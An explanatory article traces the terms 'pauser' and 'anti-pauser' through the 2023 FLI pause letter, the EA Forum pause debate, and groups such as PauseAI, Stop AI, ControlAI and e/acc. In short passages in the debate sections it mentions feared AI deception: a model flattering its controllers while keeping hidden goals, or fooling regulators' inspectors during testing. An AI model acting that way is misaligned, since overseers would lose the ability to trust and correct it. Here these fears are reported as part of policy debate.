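# "Pausers" and "anti-pausers": the names for the two sides of the AI pause debate

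## The March 2023 pause letter and the names for its two sides

"Pauser" and "anti-pauser" are informal names for people who support or oppose a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. "Pause advocate" is a more formal name for a supporter. The words came from the arguments over an open letter of March 2023. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months.

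The fear behind the letter is older than current AI technology. Some researchers think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They point to the unsolved problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) traced the letter's argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that malice or an engineering error might produce an AI with the aim and the power to destroy humanity. For years the people who took this most seriously were a small group, many of whom belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts how this subculture became one of the public faces of the dispute over AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

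### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm.

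Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring power by the computation used in training, so that a pause would cover only training runs above some threshold. People now call the models at the top of that scale frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as any yet trained.

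The proposed pause had a minimum length of six months but no end date. FLI conceded in its FAQ that the coordination it wanted would take longer than that, and the letter's bolded sentence allowed powerful systems only "once we are confident" that their effects will be good and their risks manageable. One person could therefore sign in support of a short pause and another in support of a stop of unknown length.

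The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. FLI had consulted both on the text. Communications of the ACM also listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, and noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed. FLI's page shows 31,810 signatures. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) puts the figure above 50,000 within two months, perhaps because it includes names that FLI had not checked. Pranksters had added false names in the first days.

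Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Both signed anyway. Some respondents wanted to give companies an excuse for caution, and others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. The respondents shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast. The sample is small and self-selected, so it cannot show how common such doubts were among the thousands of signatories, but a few clear cases are enough to establish that signing did not imply a wish for the pause. Struckman and Kupiec complained that the public had put nearly everyone in a generic "letter supporter" category.

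The signatories also had different fears. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, signed the letter but rejected the worry that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control. According to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), he worried about the wide use of "mediocre AI", including by criminals and terrorists.

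### "Shut it all down"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium was better than none, but that FLI was understating the danger and asking for too little.

Yudkowsky argued that a lab could train a system smarter than humans without noticing, and that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human life. In his view, a system indifferent to people would still use the matter they are made of for other things, and people would lose any contest with it. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here would kill everyone. He thought solving the problem could reasonably take 30 years or more, so a six-month pause would make almost no difference.

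Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his plan, states would shut down the big computing clusters, track every graphics chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. They should also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. After an outcry, he added that he had not proposed first use of nuclear weapons, but had meant that states should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. He also said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

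People who shared his fear disagreed about the remedy. In the EA Forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Rob Bensinger saw nothing unusual in the proposal for anyone who thinks advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. David Mathers objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty is not enforcing the treaty. Another commenter, also frightened of advanced AI, attributed the disagreement to different estimates of the risk. He thought the plan makes sense if doom is more than 99 per cent likely, but is "absolutely insane" if the chance is under 20 per cent. That seems right but incomplete, since even someone at 99 per cent would have to believe that the threat of airstrikes could sustain a moratorium. Others worried about losing the goodwill of people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI.

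### Critics who did not want faster AI

Some of the fiercest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, blamed present harms on the people and corporations who deploy automated systems. It called for regulation to promote transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices.

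Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted the four as agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, but objecting that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. None of these criticisms is an argument for developing AI faster.

*A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in AI Snake Oil, set a speculative version of each danger FLI named beside one already doing damage. In response to FLI's warning about floods of machine-made propaganda, they pointed to the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool. When FLI asked whether to automate away all jobs, they cited artists whose work companies had used without payment. They argued that a pause on new models would fix none of this. They also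 doubted that anyone could contain the technology, since a compressed model roughly in GPT-3's class already ran on a 2020 laptop. They wanted product safety and consumer protection law applied to each use of AI. FLI replied in its FAQ that it cared about present harms too and that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive". The reply is fair about FLI's intentions, but it does not answer the complaint about where public attention was going.

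### Critics who thought a pause would fail or do harm

Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, came closest to the position "anti-pauser" now suggests. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, argued that the letter exaggerated AI's potential for harm and that labs would not pause unless governments forced them to, which would damage competition and innovation. He added that six months would make little difference to a process that would take decades. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) listed Yann LeCun of Meta, Bill Gates and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt among the opponents. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, called the pause a bad idea that would not work anyway, because people advance through trial and error. Reid Hoffman, co-founder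 of the AI company Inflection, objected to the letter's tactics, telling Axios in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that it was "virtue signaling" and that its writers had lost the trust of the developers they needed.

Several of these arguments apply to one kind of pause but not another. Ng and Yudkowsky both argued that six months was too short to matter, but Ng took this as a reason not to pause and Yudkowsky as a reason to stop indefinitely. FLI answered the worry that other countries would overtake those that paused by saying that six months is not long enough to catch up. That is a reasonable defence of a six-month pause but not of an indefinite one, which would need the worldwide agreement that Yudkowsky demanded.

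People who feared a catastrophe from AI did not necessarily support a pause. Goudarzi (2023) reported in May on a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed it, and their companies continued to build frontier models.

### A warning about two camps

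*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, published in December 2023, treats the details of the pause debate as secondary to the conflict of identity that the letter exposed. The conflict was between people most concerned with AI's existing social effects and people most concerned with future systems that escape human control. The paper calls the stereotypes of these two groups "Ethics" and "Alignment", and advises readers short of time to skip the description of the stereotypes and go straight to the debunking.

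In their account, "Ethics" resented years of dismissal and the money and attention going to hypothetical dangers, while "Alignment" felt that its opponents answered arguments with ridicule. The main real difference was how likely each side thought uncontrollable AI was. Both distrusted the technology companies and worried about competitive pressure, and many people fitted neither description. Their account drew on political science to explain the harm the labels do. When people sort themselves into exclusive groups, each side loses the members who could explain it to the other.

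The division between "Ethics" and "Alignment" differs from the division between supporters and opponents of a pause. Gebru and Ng both rejected the letter but agreed about little else in AI policy. Marcus signed it for reasons closer to Gebru's than to Yudkowsky's.

### What people called each other

In the spring of 2023, writers mostly used phrases to describe the two sides. The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) described the letter as "advocating for a pause", using the verb that later gave rise to "pause advocate". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the economist Tyler Cowen was "very opposed to a pause" and was amplifying every voice in "the opposing camp".

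| Date in 2023 | Words | Who used them, and of whom | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 29 March | "the opposing camp" | Mowshowitz, of opponents | Neutral |
| 31 March | "advocating for a pause" | Akhil, of FLI's letter | Self-description |
| April | "AI doomsayers", "AI doomers" | Ng, of people who forecast AI catastrophe | Insult |
| April | "AI optimists" | Ng, of the other side, his own | Self-description |
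| 11 April | "the faction calling for a 'pause'" | ETCentric, of supporters | Neutral |
| June | "letter supporter" | Struckman and Kupiec, of how the public saw signatories | Neutral, but criticised as too crude |
| September | "AI pause advocate" | Holly Elmore's affiliation in the EA Forum debate | Self-description |

The earliest dated use of "pause advocate" that searches found is the label beside Elmore's name in that debate, where most other participants had an employer beside theirs. She also wrote of "Pause advocacy" herself in the comments.

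Searches found no dated use of "pauser", "pause-er", "pro-pause", "anti-pause" or "anti-pauser" from 2023, so nobody can yet say who coined them or whether they began as insults. People may well have used them, since much of the quarrel took place on Twitter, where old posts are hard to find, and anyone can add "anti-" to a noun without leaving a traceable origin. Still, the surviving names for opponents describe a mood, as "optimists" does, or just a side. Supporters got similar insults. Effective accelerationists, an online movement for faster technology, called advocates of caution "decels". Such words describe temperament or belief, whereas "pauser" describes a position on policy, and a person can hold the belief without supporting the policy, as Altman did.

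People soon began treating the pause as a yes-or-no question. Holden Karnofsky, who was working on policies under which AI companies would tie further scaling to safety measures, recalled that several people had urged him to state publicly whether he was "in favor of an AI pause". He wrote the post *We're not ready* in reply.

A post was needed because the word "pause" doesn't specify who should stop doing what, when they should start, or what date or event should end the pause. FLI wanted all labs to pause immediately for six months or more, while Yudkowsky wanted every country to pause immediately and indefinitely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the opinions in that September's EA Forum debate into four kinds of pause and a fifth position, no pause at all. The word "pauser" hides these differences. It covers Yudkowsky, who did not sign the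 letter, but is an awkward label for Vardi, who did. "Anti-pauser" is even less precise, since it names people by what they reject and there were at least three things to reject: the diagnosis, the remedy, and the chance that anyone would carry it out.

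## The September 2023 EA Forum debate and its five kinds of pause

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, asked a group of writers whether people worried about AI should campaign for a pause. In his introduction to *AI Pause Debate Week*, he wrote that the FLI letter seemed unlikely to stop the labs but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. He modelled the format loosely on Cato Unbound, an online magazine whose contributors publish essays replying to one another.

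The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* began on 16 September with essays by policy researcher David Manheim, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, and Nora Belrose of the AI research group EleutherAI. Rob Bensinger, Matthew Barnett, Holly Elmore, Quintin Pope and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab published theirs over the next nine days. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten that October, complained that "most people posted their manifesto and went home." The exception was Belrose's essay, which received 167 comments, compared with ten for Manheim's, which was written to frame the whole debate.

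### Alexander's five categories

The participants roughly agreed on what a workable pause would contain. Governments would ban training above some threshold, such as the computing power used for GPT-4, and leave smaller models alone. They would monitor advanced chips at home and refuse to sell them to countries that didn't join the pause. The participants disagreed about most other questions, including whether such a pause was possible.

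In Alexander's first category, the simple pause, AI companies stop now, for six months or longer, and start again when the time is up. The FLI letter asked for this kind of pause. Alexander reported that the organisers could not find one participant to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. He saw the letter as a compromise that nobody really supported. That is slightly too strong, since Bensinger wrote that a voluntary, temporary moratorium seemed obviously good to him. But Bensinger thought it would barely improve humanity's chances, and he was arguing for something much bigger.

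One objection to the simple pause is that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. Another is that the most safety-conscious companies would be the most likely to obey, and would lose ground to the rest. The objection that came up most in the debate was compute overhang. AI improves partly because researchers find better methods and partly because chips get faster and cheaper. A ban on large training runs slows research a little and chip progress hardly at all. When the ban ends, companies can immediately use all the computing power that has built up, so capabilities jump instead of improving gradually. Gradual improvement lets researchers find the faults in each model before a much stronger one arrives.

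Belrose calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause.

Her figures assume that chipmakers would not change their plans in response to a pause. In the comments on *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (Larsen, 2023), tlevin pointed out that much of the expected demand for future chips comes from people who want to train huge models. If a pause led Nvidia to cut its research budget, or the manufacturer TSMC to shelve a new factory, the jump would be smaller. Larsen also expected AI to fall somewhat short of its old trend after a pause, because impressive models attract the money that pays for the next ones. Another reader, Greg Colbourn, proposed raising the limit in steps and testing the models trained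 at each step. Belrose had doubted in her essay that politics would produce such a careful schedule. The size of the overhang therefore depends on how chipmakers respond and how governments lift the ban, and nobody in the debate had good evidence about either.

A surgical pause starts later, just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. It lasts as long as the leader can pause without losing its lead. Alexander reasoned that if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West should pause for slightly less than two years. In theory the leading lab could do this alone. Alexander cited the anonymous researcher's essay, "Aim for conditional pauses", for this strategy. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Zach Stein-Perlman, another contributor, added that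 a government might see its rival catching up and end the pause early, just when the overhang could do most harm.

Under a regulatory pause, governments halt frontier development until they have set up an agency that can inspect and license new models. Countries that refuse to cooperate or to build their own regulators lose access to chips. Alexander named Manheim and Larsen as its defenders. He expected the agency to be overcautious, like American drug regulators, who in his view keep medicines safe but approve very few. Someone who fears extinction might gladly accept that. The main objection, from people who are even more afraid, is that a sufficiently capable AI might deceive its inspectors or do its damage while they were testing it.

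Supporters of a total stop want it to start now, bind every country that could build frontier AI, and last until somebody knows how to build such systems safely. Bensinger defended this view, and Alexander thought it also lay behind Elmore's essay, which urged campaigners to take their case to the public. Alexander did not think a stop could last more than a few decades, because chips and training methods keep improving and eventually a person could train a dangerous model on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or abandon the stop.

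Belrose argued for the fifth option, no pause. She predicted that if only some countries paused, the least careful researchers would take jobs with labs in countries that hadn't, often working remotely. She also expected law-abiding labs to look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and the question of when to lift the pause to become a culture war.

Alexander himself was willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause, with a stronger version if other countries joined and a weaker one if they didn't. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. But he thought that without AI, people would probably be dead or in steep decline within a century, so he didn't want a pause to last for ever.

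### Sorting eight participants

The table shows whether each person wanted frontier development to halt at once, and whether they would support a halt under some condition they thought might arise. The entries for Pope, Elmore and the anonymous researcher follow Alexander's account.

| Participant | When it starts | What ends it | Who must join | Halt now? | Halt on some condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
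| Belrose | Never | Nothing to end | Opposed even if every country joined | No | No |
| Barnett | Unsure about a brief pause, against an indefinite one | Perhaps nothing, which was his worry | A lasting pause would probably need a world government | No | Perhaps, if catastrophe were clearly imminent |
| Pope | Made no such proposal | Nothing to end | Nobody | No | Unclear |
| Anonymous researcher | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Rivals catching up | In theory, one leading lab | No | Yes |
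| Larsen | When a regulator sees the danger coming | Strong arguments that the systems are safe | The United States, then others | No | Yes |
| Manheim | Laws now, with a ban from 2025 | Expert agreement that a type of system is safe | Many countries together | Not under any existing plan | Yes |
| Bensinger | Now | Enough progress on alignment | Eventually every country, but partial steps help | Yes | Yes |
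| Elmore | Now | Working alignment or effective regulation, if either comes | Governments, under public pressure | Yes | Yes |

There are two pausers on the first test and at least five on the second. Larsen, Manheim and the anonymous researcher count as pausers only on the second.

Either side could quote Larsen's essay. Near the top he wrote, "I am not advocating for a pause right now." He thought a six-month pause would probably just delay training runs that companies had already scheduled, and that a year's pause would gain little time and end in a large jump. But he put the chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe would exist by 2030 at more than 20 per cent. He wanted a federal regulator that could order a moratorium in an emergency, and he favoured building the world's capacity for a long pause.

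Manheim is even harder to classify. He wrote that he could not support any concrete proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent, because there were no criteria, political backing or means of enforcement. He thought a voluntary six-month pause was closer to a distraction than a serious plan. But he wanted every country to immediately pass a law that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. Few people would call him an anti-pauser given that plan, but calling him a pauser suggests he supported the pause proposals he had rejected.

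Pope was answering a different question. According to Astral Codex Ten, he feared that AI would concentrate power among dictators or corporations. He would support rules that helped small labs catch up, and oppose rules that left AI to a few large companies because those companies were considered safer.

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, opposed legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. He said he was quite uncertain about a brief pause, so whether he counts as an anti-pauser depends on the kind of pause. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He argued that a temporary pause could become indefinite by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power, imposed in 2011 after the Fukushima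 accident, became part of a plan to close every reactor.

Barnett argued against such a pause because of what enforcing it would require. He estimated that training a human-level AI should eventually need only about 10^24 calculations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised hardware costs by 1,000 per cent, about a decade of progress would offset the increase. Training methods were improving faster than chips, often through small experiments that anyone could publish. Any country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined. He concluded that only something like a global police state could maintain a pause for more than a few decades, though he said he was unsure.

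One reader accepted much of this but rejected the conclusion, arguing that states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism, so the pause would more likely collapse. Alexander agreed, saying that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. I find no answer to this objection in Barnett's figures, which show that a long pause would be hard to enforce but give little indication of whether governments would go to such lengths to enforce it.

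Barnett was also sympathetic to requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and to requiring licences for deploying powerful systems. Larsen wanted to require licences for developing such systems. The two would probably get opposite labels, but their practical disagreement is about how early the licence should apply and how hard it should be to get.

### The argument under Belrose's essay

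Belrose's essay, "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", separated the ideal pause from the one that governments would probably adopt if campaigners succeeded. She assumed the real pause would cover only some countries, because each had so much to gain by refusing a treaty or by signing and cheating. She also thought alignment was going well, partly because researchers can read and alter every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. A pause, she argued, would limit them to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Critics including Steven Byrnes and Rafael Harth replied that a model can learn to say nice things to the people who control it while keeping other goals.

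Manheim objected to Belrose's use of the word "pause". He accused her of a "giant straw man" because she had assumed a temporary measure by some countries, whereas he wanted a stopgap that would lead to stronger international regulation. Belrose said she could not see the difference. A stopgap is temporary by definition, she argued, and calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee that a global agreement will follow. Without that agreement, the world would be left with the partial pause she had described.

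Manheim answered with quotations from several of the debate's essays, including his own statement that nobody could yet monitor or enforce an immediate, temporary pause and Larsen's denial that he was advocating a pause right now. The quotations support him on what the essayists proposed. They don't settle the matter, because Belrose was predicting what would happen if people campaigned for a pause, and a campaign can produce a policy that none of its leaders wanted. She was entitled to make that prediction, but she would have prevented some confusion by calling it one at the start.

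She also opposed a global pause. Her opposition was "disjunctive", meaning that either of her two reasons was enough on its own. She thought an effective global pause was very unlikely, and if one did work, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. She put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent.

By her numbers, even a pause that eliminated the alignment risk would reduce that risk by at most two percentage points, but it would create a 30 to 40 per cent risk of tyranny, which she considered comparably bad. Someone who put the alignment risk at 60 per cent could accept her figure for tyranny and still want the pause, provided that it removed most of the alignment risk.

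Manheim criticized Belrose's tyranny figure because she had not specified whether success meant a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose gave the ordinary treaty some chance but thought enforcement would very likely require global government. Manheim pointed to the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, neither of which had led to tyranny. Gerald Monroe, another commenter, thought the better comparison was nuclear weapons, which the great powers had built as fast as they could.

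Manheim and Barnett had a similar dispute in the comments on Barnett's essay. Manheim said that nobody in the discussion, with the partial exception of Bensinger, had in mind the type of pause FLI suggested. Barnett replied that Elmore did, that tens of thousands of people had signed the letter, and that it was reasonable to take their words at face value. He had a point about the public debate, but he also said that at least four leading figures in EA seemed to have argued for an indefinite pause. His examples included Toby Ord's proposal for a "long reflection" before irreversible technological projects and Nick Bostrom's old calculation about the value of delay. A reader observed that, of the four, only Yudkowsky was loudly and publicly calling for a pause.

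On 22 September Manheim published a second essay, "How could a moratorium fail?", whose conclusions Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. His biggest surprise was "how misleading the terms being used were". He now thought many opponents had been opposing something different from what supporters meant to suggest. Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. Belrose had persuaded him that the disagreement was mostly about predictions rather than values, which he found encouraging because evidence could eventually settle such disagreements.

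Elmore thought Alexander's summary repeated the confusion. She wrote to him that he was using the opponents' terms when he treated a regulatory pause as separate from a plain one. She said people campaigning for a pause, herself included, mostly wanted a long one, during which alignment research might succeed or governments might put effective rules in place. If alignment turned out to be impossible, at least nobody would die of it. Her answer combines features that Alexander had put in separate categories. It also explains why nobody defended the simple pause, because campaigners who said just "pause" usually meant something longer.

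### Two attempts to redraw the lines

Some writers tried to use the word "pause" for more specific policies. EA Forum's *AI moratorium* lists "RSPs are pauses done right", a post of 14 October 2023 by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. An RSP, or responsible scaling policy, is a company's promise not to develop more capable models unless certain protections are ready. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* says that such policies make a pause more likely if a company cannot put the protections in place quickly enough, but that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation.

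Hubinger's title makes sense if a pause can be conditional. But this is a very broad use of the word, because a company could support a "pause" while training larger models every year, as long as it kept meeting its own conditions. Under an RSP, development continues until the company finds a reason to stop, whereas Bensinger and Elmore wanted development to stop first and resume only after someone had shown that it was safe.

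*Deconfusing Pauses*, another EA Forum post, distinguishes a long-term moratorium from slowing AI. A moratorium is meant to prevent, for a long time, the development of AI with general, human-like abilities, and would need unprecedented international cooperation. Slowing AI gives more time for alignment research or new rules. Governments can do it with ordinary regulatory and economic measures, and one country can begin without the others.

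That distinction would have helped in the argument between Belrose and Manheim. Belrose told a commenter that slowing AI in general was more reasonable than a moratorium and somewhat harder to argue against, though she still worried about overhang. She also liked the idea of regulation triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities, and did not object in principle to the United States trying to slow other countries down.

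## PauseAI, e/acc and the EA critics, 2023 to 2025

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, while essayists on the EA Forum were debating what a pause would involve. He took the idea from the FLI letter. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by Transformer in November 2025, describes PauseAI as a network of local organisations. Holly Elmore leads the American one and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British one. By 2026 PauseAI had a presence in more than 15 countries and had operated on about $600,000 since its founding. Its protests have mostly been small. Elmore's first, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, drew 25 people.

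### What PauseAI's supporters mean by "pause"

PauseAI demands much more than the short break its name suggests. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, that would ban training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took over 10^25 calculations, or if its developers could expect it to outperform GPT-4. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would have to approve large training runs. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans, would be exempt. PauseAI also urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, though it did not expect any country to hold back for long while others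 carried on.

The pause would end when people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If alignment proved impossible, the pause would never end. PauseAI Global (2026) later adopted a charter under which the pause instead lasts until binding international safety standards are in place. Governments could agree on standards long before anyone could guarantee safety, so the charter may describe a much shorter pause under the same name.

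In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, Elmore said that by "pause" she meant an indefinite, global pause. She had asked Scott Alexander to list her under "stop" in his summary of the EA Forum debate, given how he had defined his categories. But she preferred the word "pause", because she would end her campaign if somebody solved the safety problem. Alexander's term "surgical pause" had caused her "a lot of problems", since people kept asking why she didn't support one. She answered that nobody can plan to brake just before a cliff without knowing where it is.

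Each of Holly Elmore's protests had a "small ask" tied to the news and the same "big ask", "Pause AI". At OpenAI in February 2024, the small ask was for the company to reverse a change to its rules on military use. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022), a forum thread she kept adding to for years, she wrote that "Pause AI" was all most onlookers would ever know of the message.

By June 2025 Elmore had a pause-button emoji in her EA Forum username. Supporters of a rival group, Stop AI, used a stop sign. Readers can tell from the emoji which campaign a person belongs to, but not reliably which policy they support, as Elmore's request to Alexander shows. The emoji also appears when the person argues about other subjects. Elmore denied that PauseAI was an ideology and called it a coalition of all kinds of people who think a pause would be good.

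### What each protest group asks for

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them break the law at protests. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), they want a permanent and binding international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.

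Stop AI's written demands go well beyond that. It wants governments to destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4 and ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10^12 calculations, which it compares to the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But the group confuses a total with a speed. Watson could do 80 trillion calculations a second, so it would have reached the limit in about an eightieth of a second. A limit that low would leave very little room for the specialised AI tools the group says it wants to allow.

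ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI company run by Connor Leahy. It wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It holds no demonstrations and works mainly by briefing politicians. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour counted more than 300 meetings with lawmakers and 120 lawmakers who publicly supported the campaign. They refuse to campaign on other harms from AI because they think a vague dislike of the technology produces weak laws. Stop AI, by contrast, also makes demands about deepfakes and insurance claims.

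PauseAI US also wants a treaty, but it tells donors in *Donate to help Pause AI* that most of the benefit will probably come from making milder safety measures politically possible. It has also held workshops to help people write to California legislators about SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Someone could therefore support the group without expecting a pause. In 2026 the international organisation cut ties with the American one in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, objecting to attacks on people's character.

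| Group | What should stop | For how long | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Until it is safe and under democratic control (2024), or until binding standards exist (2026) | Lawful protest, lobbying |
| PauseAI US | Frontier AI development | Until people know how to do it safely | Lawful protest, letters, lobbying |
| Stop AI | AGI, and the use of existing general-purpose models | Permanently | Civil disobedience |
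| ControlAI | Superintelligence | No stated end | Briefing lawmakers, advertising |

Outsiders confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. Later that year a commenter on the EA Forum blamed PauseAI for it, then withdrew the claim after checking with a friend. Elmore replied that Stop AI's founders had hurt her group by "basically stealing our name". PauseAI's supporters also complained when a Transformer article called the groups "anti-AI", and Transformer amended it. One supporter preferred "anti-AGI", and another quoted PauseAI's statement that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists.

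### "Doomers" and "decels"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is older than the pause letter. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos, later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he argued that civilisation adapts much as living things do, because markets let many people try different things and the useful ones spread. He also argued that regulators cannot predict such a complicated system well enough to steer it, and that by making everyone behave alike they remove the variety that adaptation needs.

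He supported this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, under which the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. But the theorem describes selection within a population that survives, so it is no reason to accept a variation that might kill every member, the outcome Yudkowsky and Elmore feared.

The same notes argued against "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". Shorter names soon followed. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a transcript of a live conversation between the investor Marc Andreessen, e/acc's founders and others, dated 3 March 2023, weeks before the FLI letter. Beff said the founders had chosen the name partly to "troll" effective altruists. He spoke of a "decel psyop" and said "doomer" ideas had made clever friends of his depressed. In his account, decels wanted "top down control" and would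 get it by slowing things down. Another speaker described decels as mostly rich people cut off from the rest of society.

E/acc had names for its opponents before the pause letter. Studio Dirt listed "safetycels" alongside doomers and decels in an article that quotes a tweet from September 2023. Bankless' *Why e/acc is right*, a February 2024 interview with Verdon, had a segment on "e/acc vs. Decels". Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes Andreessen on "AI doomerism" and Verdon on "The Doomers", both attacking a residency for people who make videos about AI's dangers. Searches found no e/acc member using the word "pauser", which was not their usual word.

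"Decel" is an especially poor name for someone who supports a conditional pause. The anonymous researcher in the EA Forum debate wanted labs to keep building until just before AI became dangerous. An accelerationist could agree with the researcher about every model released so far, and the two could usefully argue about what evidence of danger would justify stopping. Calling the researcher a decel groups them with Stop AI, which wants to destroy models that already exist. In April 2025 a satirist proposed that PauseAI and e/acc switch sides. The joke depends on there being two sides, and the researcher didn't clearly belong to either.

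Some people objected to the names they were given. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in December 2023 that accelerationists were calling some of the most pro-technology people "decels", including supporters of nuclear power like himself. He thought that anyone who asked "are you pro acceleration or a doomer?" had already taken a side. A contributor to the EA Forum objected that "doomer" turns a belief into an identity, so that people who stop thinking catastrophe is likely when the evidence changes also have to leave a tribe. The contributor had assumed the word meant someone who put the chance of doom above 80 per cent, but asked people at a party and got several other definitions.

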